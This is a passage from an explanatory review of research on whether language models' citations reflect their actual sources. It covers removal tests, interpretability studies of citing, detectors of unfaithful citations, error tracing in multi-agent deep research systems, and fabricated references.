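| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76% | 36% | 84% | 68% |
| Had to submit its evidence before answering | 80% | 32% | 76% | 28% |
| Could cite only entries it had visited | 72% | 40% | 80% | 24% |

The random removals are an important control, because deleting anything can disrupt an agent. They changed the standard agent's answer in 31% of cases but didn't reduce its accuracy, while removing the cited entries changed the answer in 76% of cases. The cited entries therefore held information that many of the correct answers needed.

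The citations didn't list everything that mattered. Agents visited 10 to 12 entries per question and cited about two. Two of the three agents did much worse when they had only the entries they had cited, perhaps because they had used other entries to navigate the graph. With 25 questions, each answer is worth 4 percentage points, so small differences in score mean little.

Shin and Kim (2026) got a different result with hospital records. In *GLoC-EHR*, they trained a model to list findings from a patient's record and then predict outcomes such as death in hospital. They removed the model's stored representations of the events it had cited and, for comparison, those of similar uncited events. The removals had no detectable effect on the answers. The cited findings may not have influenced the prediction, but the model also receives a compressed summary of the whole record, so it may still have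 had the same information.

A single example in *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) seems to show a larger mismatch between citation and influence. A small model correctly answered whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. When the researchers removed documents one at a time, removing one cited document had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. But their measure of influence depends mostly on how many words in the answer change, so it can count a rewording as influence. It also sets the threshold near the median for each question, which labels about half of the documents influential even if none matters much. They didn't run the removal test on the other 7,404 questions in their evaluation because it would have required about 11 runs for each one.

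### When the same fact appears in several places

If a model gives the same answer after a researcher removes the source it cited, that doesn't prove the model ignored the source, because the same fact may appear elsewhere in its input. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in long documents with charts and tables. In one survey report, a chart on page 7 gives the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The same number appears in the text on that page, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. A model that used the first chart can still answer correctly when a researcher covers that chart.

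They took questions about facts with such copies and kept those that each model answered correctly. They then covered either the location that the benchmark lists as the source or every location they had found. The table shows how many answers stayed correct:

| Model | Questions | Listed source covered | Every known location covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
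| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B, text only | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers were still correct after the first change but wrong after the second. A test that removes only one location would wrongly suggest that these answers didn't depend on the document. The remaining correct answers didn't all come from memory, since some values were still visible in a figure or logo that the researchers hadn't covered.

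These copies are common enough to affect evaluations. About a fifth of the applicable questions in the main sample had a copy outside the listed source, and for financial reports, the share was about half. The copies also affected ContextCite, which estimates the influence of each part of the input by removing many random combinations of parts. It divided the credit among the copies, so the listed source got about a third of the score it got when the fact appeared only once.

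Covering every copy of the fact shows whether an answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. If pages 7 and 34 both contain the figure and the model cites page 7, no combination of removals can show which page it used, as Yuan and colleagues point out.

The model's memory can act as another copy. Abbas and colleagues tested whether removal could distinguish answers that their substitution test had traced to memory from those traced to the text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random answer from memory as more likely to be from memory than a random answer from the text. Guessing gives 0.5. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.51.

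They suggest that removal works poorly because, unlike substitution, it doesn't force the model to choose. If a page with the correct date is removed, the model can still give that date from memory or another page.

A more precise method did better, with an average score of 0.79. It compares the model's predictions with and without documents at the exact point in the answer where the disputed value appears. But it partly measures whether the model can produce the value without documents, and a model that can do this may still take the value from a document. When Abbas and colleagues looked only at values that Qwen2.5 7B could produce unaided, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.65. They also tried using the method to flag citations attached to answers from memory, but on every model, more than half of the flags were wrong.

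## What happens inside a model when it adds a citation?

Researchers have traced part by part how a model decides to cite, but only in one model. Its decision depends heavily on whether the document and the question name the same thing. That could lead a model to cite a page that is on topic but contradicts its answer, although nobody has yet tested this directly. Other studies have found internal signals that differ between answers read from a text and answers recalled from memory. Detectors built on such signals do better than chance at finding bad citations, but in one test two-thirds of their warnings were false.

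### Copying values between two runs

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how the content of a document reaches the answer. A feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. Researchers often treat these networks as the place where the model stores facts. The attention heads and the feed-forward network both add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

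Activation patching tests which parts of a model a behaviour depends on. Researchers run the model on two inputs that lead to different behaviour and save the internal values, or activations, from both runs. They then repeat one run, replacing one part's activations with those from the other run. If the behaviour changes, it depends on something those activations carry. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classes the technique as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which looks for the intermediate steps between a cause and its effect. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) illustrates the technique with an early use in finding where a model retrieves the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

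In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss applied activation patching to citations in Llama 3.1 8B. In one run, the model receives the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and is asked for the capital of Uganda. In the other, the document is an irrelevant sentence with the same structure and length. The prompt tells the model to add "[1]" if it uses the document, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After "Kampala", the model writes either an opening bracket or a full stop.

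Let *d* be the model's raw score (logit) for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. The effect of a patch is then

score = (*d* after patching − *d* with the irrelevant document) / (*d* with the relevant document − *d* with the irrelevant document).

Suppose *d* is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one head's values from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises *d* to −1, the score is 1/6, so that head restores about 17% of the difference. Copying in this direction tests whether a part can induce a citation, while copying the other way tests whether the citation needs that part.

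### From a shared name to a citation mark

The process starts with the word "Uganda", which appears in both the document and the question. The first layer's feed-forward network adds information to the word in the document, and this information then reaches the same word in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet replacing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that these values mark the country as one the document mentions.

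The middle layers, roughly 10 to 20, seem to combine several conditions. Corrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single head could induce it. Copying one helpful head from the relevant run typically restored only 10% to 30%. We'd expect this if a citation requires several conditions at once, because removing one would stop it and supplying one wouldn't be enough. In the late layers, other parts raise the bracket's score relative to the full stop's. Because the measure is the difference between the two scores, it can't show whether these parts promote the citation or only suppress the full stop.

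The researchers then tried to control citing by multiplying the outputs of the parts they had found. Multiplying by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations, with a small loss of accuracy. When they applied one setting to all the questions, stronger outputs produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, while weaker outputs reduced both. So these parts at least partly control how much the model cites in general, which limits how well adjusting them can separate good citations from bad ones.

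They also tested the same parts, without retuning, on 6,808 questions that require several documents. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, so nearly all answers still failed. Some failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number.

If a shared name is a large part of what triggers a citation, then a page about the Sydney Harbour Bridge could trigger one whatever opening date it gives. The experiment can't confirm this because its irrelevant documents changed both the subject and the fact, never the fact alone. A simple follow-up would be to give the model the sentence "Jinja is the capital of Uganda" and see whether it writes "Kampala" and cites the document anyway.

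### Does citing run beside answering?

Van Dort and Heuss argue that a model can produce a citation through a separate process that runs in parallel with the answer and relies on shallow cues. They reason that if the citation depended on how the model had used the document, the model's internal representation of the answer as it writes should be central to the decision to cite. In their patching experiments, that representation wasn't among the strongest influences on the decision. This would fit the planting test, in which a few copied words can lead the model to cite a passage it didn't need.

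But "not among the most decisive" is a much weaker claim than "independent". The same experiments showed a cluster of effects at the final answer tokens, and the paper describes a correct answer token as necessary but not sufficient for a citation. Some effect at those tokens is unavoidable, because the model uses the values at the "Kampala" position to choose what comes next.

The researchers also didn't map the parts that produce the answer, as they acknowledge, so they can't say how many of those parts contribute to the citation. There may be some overlap, since amplifying the citation parts in their steering experiments raised the share of correct answers on the multi-document questions from 55% to 64%. Even if the two processes are separate, both could depend on the same document, in which case the citation would still point to where the answer came from.

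Llama very probably knows the capital of Uganda, so it could write "Kampala" from memory in both runs, and then there is little reason to expect the citation to depend on how the model found the answer. Questions that the model can answer only from the document would be a better test. The patching experiments also covered only one fairly small model. They gave it one document at a time, so it decided whether to cite but never which source to cite, while an assistant with ten search results has to decide both. I therefore read the study as good evidence that shallow matching influences citing, and as a reason to investigate whether citing and answering are separate.

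### Signals that separate text from memory

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values to see what information they contain. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned, and labelled each answer by whether it followed the statement or the model's memory. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found that a sign of the conflict appears first, then signs of which source the model will use, both before the model has written its answer.

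Probes trained on conflicts may learn how a model resolves a disagreement rather than where an answer comes from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) avoided this by leaving only one source available. If a model could name an entity unaided, the researchers deleted the name from a Wikipedia passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, their best probes identified the source with a macro-F1 of 0.95 to 0.96. Classifiers given only the passage's wording reached about 0.65 to 0.68, so word choice explains some but not most of the result.

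The probes did worse in the cases that matter most for contradictions. When the text and the model's memory conflicted, macro-F1 fell to between 0.77 and 0.81. When an unrelated paragraph happened to contain the answer's words, a simple probe scored 0.72 and a more complex one scored 0.54, which is close to guessing.

When the text and the model's memory both contained the answer, the simple probe attributed 87% of answers to the text. Removal tests work poorly in these cases, so a reliable probe would be very useful. But either source would produce the same words, so there is no independent way to check the 87% figure.

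Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for signals in answers that their documents contradict or don't support. They defined two scores:

- The external context score takes the parts of the documents that an attention head weights most and measures how similar their representation is to that of the word being written.
- The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction of the next word.

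In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores in faithful answers than in unfaithful ones. The later feed-forward networks had higher knowledge scores in unfaithful answers. ReDeEP, the resulting detector, computes a weighted sum of selected scores, which rises with the knowledge scores and falls with the context scores. The heads had usually attended to the right text, but the model lost this information while writing, and this was the main problem. An answer can therefore contradict a passage that the model processed.

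A different approach compares the model's predictions with and without each sentence of its documents. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time and add up the changes over the whole answer:

score of a sentence = sum over the answer's tokens of JSD(prediction with all sentences, prediction without that sentence).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to at most 1 bit. For the answer "A mosquito has two wings", the highest-scoring sentence mentioned "a pair of wings", and the word "two" changed most.

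The researchers then made the same comparison for individual heads and feed-forward networks, and found the most affected heads mainly in the higher layers. They reduced the output of the top-ranked parts whenever those parts moved the prediction away from the answer. Some of the model's answers contradicted the truth even though the relevant text contained it. In a test on 200 questions, reducing the output of the top-ranked parts cut the rate of these errors from 13.4% to 8.2%, while doing the same to random parts gave 12.7%. So the top-ranked parts affect whether an answer agrees with its text, at least in the one model they tested this way.

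If every sentence has a score near zero, the answer may have come from memory, or the documents may have been irrelevant. Like other removal tests, this one can mislead if the same fact appears in two sentences.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same attention head can rely more on the text for one input and more on memory for another, depending on what it receives from earlier layers. So a model also doesn't divide neatly into parts that use the text and parts that use memory.

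### How well do the signals catch bad citations?

Most of these detectors judge whole answers. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, instead examined the moment when a model writes the number of a citation. Two Llama models wrote long reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported its sentence. FACTUM uses four scores:

- how closely the citation's representation matches the document text that the model attends to
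- how much attention goes to the very first token of the input, which models seem to use when combining information
- how large a change the feed-forward networks make
- whether the attention heads and feed-forward networks push the representation in the same direction

The feed-forward networks made larger changes when the citation was correct. This looks like the opposite of the ReDeEP result, in which memory contributed more to unfaithful answers. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model's memory confirms what the document contains. That is possible, but their score measures only the size of the change, not what information it adds. The two studies also measure different moments, since a model has usually already written the fact by the time it writes the citation number. The direction score is even harder to interpret, because in the larger model, whether it was higher or lower for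 correct citations depended on the classifier.

The table compares how well detectors pick out the bad cases, using AUC, which is the same measure as AUROC (0.5 is guessing).

| Detector | Task | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReDeEP, Llama 2 7B and 13B | unfaithful answers, RAGTruth | 0.75 and 0.82 |
| Sparse features, Llama 2 7B and 13B | unfaithful answers, RAGTruth | 0.84 and 0.90 |
| ReDeEP, Llama 2 7B and 13B | unfaithful answers, TRIVIA+ | 0.59 and 0.60 |
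| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reading only the text | unfaithful answers, TRIVIA+ | 0.77 |
| ReDeEP's scores, Llama 3.1 8B | bad citations | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | bad citations | 0.67 |
| FACTUM, Llama 3.1 8B | bad citations | 0.69 to 0.74 |

FACTUM's advantage over ReDeEP depends on the classifier that combines the scores. The paper's headline 37.5% improvement comes from the classifier with which ReDeEP did worst. Perplexity, a simple measure of how little probability the model assigned to its own text, already reaches 0.67.

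About 19% of the larger model's citations were bad. At its best setting, FACTUM caught 69% of them, but only 33% of the citations it flagged were bad. Out of 1,000 citations, it would flag about 385, roughly 255 of them wrongly. It also groups sources that don't address a claim with sources that contradict it. The paper includes one example of a contradiction, in which a model gives a drug dose of 100 mg, as one document does, but cites another that gives 10 mg. One example can't show whether contradictions produce a distinct pattern inside the model.

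The sparse features come from *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025). A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal values as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than the original values. The researchers selected the features that best predicted unfaithful answers in labelled examples. Their method worked better than ReDeEP on the same data, but each model needs its own autoencoder.

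Good results on one dataset may not carry over to another. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) ran ReDeEP on TRIVIA+, their new benchmark with much longer documents, and ReDeEP's AUC fell to about 0.60. Part of the drop has other causes, since Llama hadn't written any of the answers it was assessing, and 14% to 22% of the cases were too long to process and received a neutral score. But on RAGTruth, assessing other models' answers had lowered the AUC only to about 0.73.

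Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on TRIVIA+ without access to any internal values. It flagged 83% of answers that contradicted their documents and 74% of answers with claims the documents didn't mention, but this difference could be due to chance.

*RAGognizer* (2026), which trains a detector as part of the model, reached an AUC of 0.94 when a document contradicted the model's memory and 0.69 when there was no document. A specialized fact-checking model did about as well in the first case, so internal signals have no clear advantage yet over comparing an answer with its source to find contradictions. Internal signals could still help explain how a contradiction arose, but only for people with access to the model's internal values, which companies don't usually provide for commercial assistants.

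## Where do citation errors enter when an agent reads many pages?

A deep research agent passes information through several models before one of them writes the report, and a claim can lose its citation or gain a wrong one at each step. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced 84.7% of the errors in reports from AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, to the agent that wrote the final text. Most of those errors were missing or incomplete citations rather than invented facts. Longer searches may make citations less accurate. In another study, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed a fact check fell from 79% to 17% as the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150.

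### From web page to report

Open-source deep research systems usually divide the work among three kinds of agent, each a model with its own instructions and input:

- A searcher compresses web pages into extracts or summaries.
- A researcher turns the searcher's output into notes with citations.
- An orchestrator hands out the research tasks and assembles the notes into a cited report.

Some commercial systems have a similar structure. In *Anthropic*, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of its Research feature, in which a lead agent starts several subagents that search in parallel and condense what they find. "The essence of search is compression," the company writes. A diagram in The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* also shows a separate subagent for citations.

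The orchestrator mostly works from notes about the pages rather than the pages themselves. In those notes, a claim and its citation are separate pieces of text, so either can be lost while the other remains.

Hirsch and colleagues followed one invented fact through AI-Q. It concerned a new US Space Force office that coordinates work in the region between the Earth and the Moon:

1. The searcher summarized several articles about the office. It added that tracking data would go into joint databases for military and civilian users, which none of the articles mentioned.
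2. The researcher repeated this in its note and attached the links that came with the summary.
3. The orchestrator wrote that there were plans to put tracking data into shared databases, and cited three real articles.

The researcher and the orchestrator both reported their inputs accurately. A reader who opened the articles would find no such plan and might blame the model that wrote the report, but the error had entered two steps earlier.

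In another case, the facts had a source but the citation was wrong. A researcher took figures for pension funds' infrastructure investments from several documents but cited only an OECD report that didn't support them. The orchestrator then copied both the figures and the citation.

### Testing each step against its own inputs

Comparing a finished report with its cited pages reveals errors but not where they began, so Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with the inputs that agent received. For each sentence, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) checks whether the inputs contain supporting passages, then whether those passages have citations, and finally whether the sentence carries the citations it needs. The first check that fails determines the type of error.

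Suppose an orchestrator receives three notes about the Sydney Harbour Bridge: "It opened in March 1932 [1]", "It carries eight lanes of traffic [2]" and, with no citation, "Its arch spans 503 metres". It could then make four kinds of error:

| Error | Example sentence in the report |
| --- | --- |
| Hallucination: the inputs don't fully support the sentence | The bridge opened in 1930 [1]. |
| Uncited input reliance: the supporting note has no citation | The arch spans 503 metres [1]. |
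| Uncited output: the sentence drops the note's citation | The bridge opened in March 1932. |
| Insufficient citations: the sentence keeps only some of them | The bridge opened in March 1932 and carries eight lanes of traffic [1]. |

Only the first sentence contradicts its source. But "hallucination" also covers claims the inputs don't mention, so the results don't give a separate rate for contradictions.

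The test treats an agent's inputs as correct, so an agent passes if it repeats a claim that an earlier agent made up. To find where an error in the final report began, the researchers start with the faulty sentence and trace its supporting passages back from agent to agent until they reach an agent that fails the test.

To check the test, two annotators each labelled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The test matched the human labels in 76% of cases (kappa 0.62), while the two annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71. Because the test differed from the human labels about a quarter of the time, small differences between agents' scores are weak evidence of a real difference.

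### Which steps make the mistakes?

Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on a public leaderboard, on 20 research questions. They sampled between 110 and 200 outputs from each agent. The table shows the main agents:

| System | Agent | Model | Outputs with a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | searcher, extracts from one page | search service | 3.8% |
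| AI-Q | searcher, summary of several pages | search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | searcher, summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | reporter, which drafts the report | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | orchestrator, which edits the draft | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
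| TrajectoryKit | searcher, summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made by far the fewest citation errors, partly because everything in a one-page summary comes from the same source, so the citation can't point to the wrong page.

The model seems to matter too. TrajectoryKit uses one small model for every step, and most of the mistakes at each step were hallucinations. In the other two systems, the orchestrators use stronger models and hallucinate less. In AI-Q, for example, hallucinations accounted for 79% of the researcher's mistakes and 31% of the orchestrator's. But Hirsch and colleagues didn't run the same system with different models, so they can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role.

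In the finished reports, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The tracing method attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher, although the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report. The method also works backwards and stops at the first agent that fails. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% may therefore overstate the share of errors that began with the orchestrator.

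About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In one citation mistake, the orchestrator paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and left out the link. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the identifiers of internal notes, which are meaningless to readers. The evaluation ignored these identifiers, so MS-Agent's recall was low partly because it didn't convert them into links. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often precise but invented statistics attached to real sources.

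A hallucination in this sense can still agree with the cited page. AI-Q's orchestrator wrote a sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for safer food, and parts of it were not in its notes. The cited page discussed some of those parts, which suggests that the model drew them from its training. Checking the sentence only against the page would not have shown that they were missing from the notes.

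Commercial systems also sometimes cite the wrong page when they have retrieved one that supports the claim. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial systems and one open-source system on 100 questions. Errors of this kind affected between 7.5% and 12.6% of the commercial systems' claims, compared with 21.4% of the open-source system's. A further 10% to 15% of claims had no support in any retrieved page. The questions were selected or altered to provoke errors, so these rates are poor estimates for everyday use.

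Studies of search agents that give short answers also find that errors are more common late in the process. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) annotated 2,790 recorded runs and marked 2.9% of retrieval steps as errors, compared with 60.5% of decision steps and 51.8% of final answers. They counted a step as an error if it relied on an earlier mistake, so the rates for later steps include inherited errors.

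### Two small changes to AI-Q

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes separately on 50 questions. The first replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts from the pages they cited. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
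| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |

Report quality scores stayed about the same. The figures after ± are standard errors, and they are large enough that the 5-point gains in recall could be due to chance. All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

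The instruction did change the kind of error the orchestrator made. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, and other citation mistakes made up a larger share.

A study of a quite different task supports going back to the original text. In Liu (2026), *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, agents played text games with hidden rules, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next player. A chain of agents learned less than one agent that kept its whole history. In the worlds where this loss was largest, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of it when each agent could write its note after reading the full record of earlier games, instead of only the previous note and its own game, so most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. The games involved no citations, but a deep research agent's notes are repeatedly compressed in the same way.

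### Does more searching make citations worse?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models web search and had them write cited reports. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did well on the first two checks, with at least 94% of links working and at least 80% of pages on topic. On the fact check, their scores ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Venkit and colleagues found a similar range for deep research agents in 2025.

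*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that two deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search assistants. The rate was 13.3% for Gemini's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's.

To study the effect of longer searches, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check:

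| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average fall of about 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude). Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models have trouble keeping track of which fact came from which source when they read more pages. This is plausible, but the scoring may account for some of the fall.

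The judge compares a sentence with each of its citations separately. If a sentence combines facts from two pages, neither page supports it alone, and both citations fail. The method applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. If longer searches lead a model to combine more pages, both rules would lower the scores of those searches. The paper doesn't give the sample size for each search limit, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-5.4's sudden drop at 150 calls is noise.

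Truncating pages could also lower the scores. The judge receives at most 5,000 characters of a page when it checks the topic. The paper doesn't specify whether the fact check has the same limit, and it doesn't test how a limit affects the scores. A limit would explain the decline only if longer searches found longer pages, or facts further down the page.

A citation fails the fact check if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it, or leaves the judge uncertain. GPT-5.4's 17% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that 83% of its citations contradicted the report.

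### Contradictions that arise in a handover

A handover between models can produce a contradiction even if no model relies on its memory instead of a page. Suppose a searcher correctly summarizes the page about the bridge, and the researcher shortens the summary to an ambiguous note, "Sydney Harbour Bridge, 1930–32 [1]". The orchestrator, which doesn't receive the page, takes the first year as the opening date and writes that the bridge opened in 1930, but the cited page gives 1932.

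Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how often models contradict a claim after passing it along. They passed claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted through five different small open models in turn, asking each for a short "verified" summary. The share of outputs that contradicted the original claim rose from 1.9% after the first model to 20.7% after the fifth, with most of the increase at the third and fourth models. When the same model filled all five positions, the average rose only from 10.0% to 11.4%. The number of handovers therefore seems to matter less than which models take part.

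Memory may still have contributed to those contradictions, because a model asked for a verified summary might correct a claim that conflicts with what it learned in training. The experiment also compared each output with the original claim rather than a cited page, so it doesn't measure how often answers contradict their citations.

Agents can also overlook disagreements among their sources. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to examine 100 runs from each of two systems. GPT-5 flagged 10 runs of the first system and 23 of the second for ignoring conflicting sources or relying too heavily on one source. If a researcher's note leaves out such a disagreement, the orchestrator can't mention it in the report.

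An investigator who has the intermediate notes can see whether a wrong date first appeared in the searcher's summary, the researcher's note or the final text.

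## What is a citation worth when the model has looked nothing up?

A citation from a model that has looked nothing up suggests where to check but doesn't show where the answer came from, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model which document each fact came from. The source may not exist. In a test without web search, GPT-5.1 invented about 8% of the papers it cited, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku invented about 44%. Much less is known about how often the real sources contradict the claim.

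### Facts without labels

Suppose someone asks a model for the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and a source. Without looking anything up, the model answers 1932 and cites a history of the bridge. The date probably appeared on many pages in its training data, and the book's title may have appeared in library catalogues and bibliographies, so the model could give both without having trained on the book's text. If it wrongly gives the date as 1930, it can still cite the same book, which will then contradict the answer.

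Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) point out in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that standard training teaches a model to predict the next word of a text, but not to link each fact to the document that contained it. When asked for a reference, the model has to recall one that fits the topic or construct one from plausible names and titles.

A citation can't be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition if the model had no retrieved documents in its input. The nearest equivalent to a faithful citation would be one that names the training document the model learned the fact from.

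### Training a model to remember its sources

Khalifa and colleagues tried to add the missing labels. They generated 100,000 short documents about made-up people, with each fact in only one document. Every document had an identifier built from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The experiment had three steps:

1. They continued training TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the documents with the identifiers inserted.
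2. They trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and to give the right identifier after each answer.
3. They asked it questions about the other half.

When the document's identifier followed every sentence in training, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. Software restricted the model to existing identifiers, so the wrong ones still belonged to real documents.

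A model's ability to recall a fact seems partly separate from its ability to recall the source. When the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, the model answered more questions correctly (95.9%) but got fewer citations right (39.8%). Repeating a fact in several documents improved the answers but not the citations.

Because each fact appeared in only one document, a correct identifier also named the document the model had learned it from. In real training data, thousands of pages might give the opening date of the bridge, so there may be no single page to credit. Adding an identifier after every sentence also increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

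*Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes a more elaborate method called active indexing. It generates extra training text that links sources to facts and facts to sources, expanding 390 million tokens to 2.75 billion. Expanding all of a commercial model's training text sevenfold would be very expensive. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia.

### References that don't exist

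In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed one citation sentence at a time from 1,746 conference papers on language processing. They asked six models without search to write a replacement sentence and name as many real papers as the original had cited. They then looked up the models' references in Dimensions, a database of publications, and found 82% of those from DeepSeek V3.2 but only 40% of those from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

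A missing record doesn't prove that a model invented the paper, since the lookup also failed for 13% of the human authors' references. Liu and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 search the web for 100 of the missing titles from each of two models. Combining the lookup with this audit gives the following estimates:

| Reference | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| real paper, identified correctly | 77% | 41% |
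| real paper, wrong title | 15% | 15% |
| no such paper | 8% | 44% |

The two models garbled the titles of real papers about equally often, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from invented papers. With only 100 titles per model, the rate of invention could be between about 6% and 11% for GPT-5.1 and between 38% and 49% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt also required the models to list a fixed number of papers and to guess if unsure, which probably raised both rates. GPT-5.1 is newer, but the two models also come from different companies and differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress over time.

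Models with search can also write references from memory. Every system in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* had web search, yet each cited some invented web addresses. The study counts an address as invented if it is dead and has no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

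For four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy. This suggests the models made up some addresses instead of copying them from search results, although each model supplied only about 300 to 400 links. By contrast, 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked. When the researchers gave three newer models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each.

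Other figures show how far invented references have spread, but not how often any particular model invents them. Yin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented, after a sharp rise. The total can grow even if each new model invents fewer references, because more people use models to write. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) draws part of its test data from 647 submissions that the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 rejected for fabricated references.

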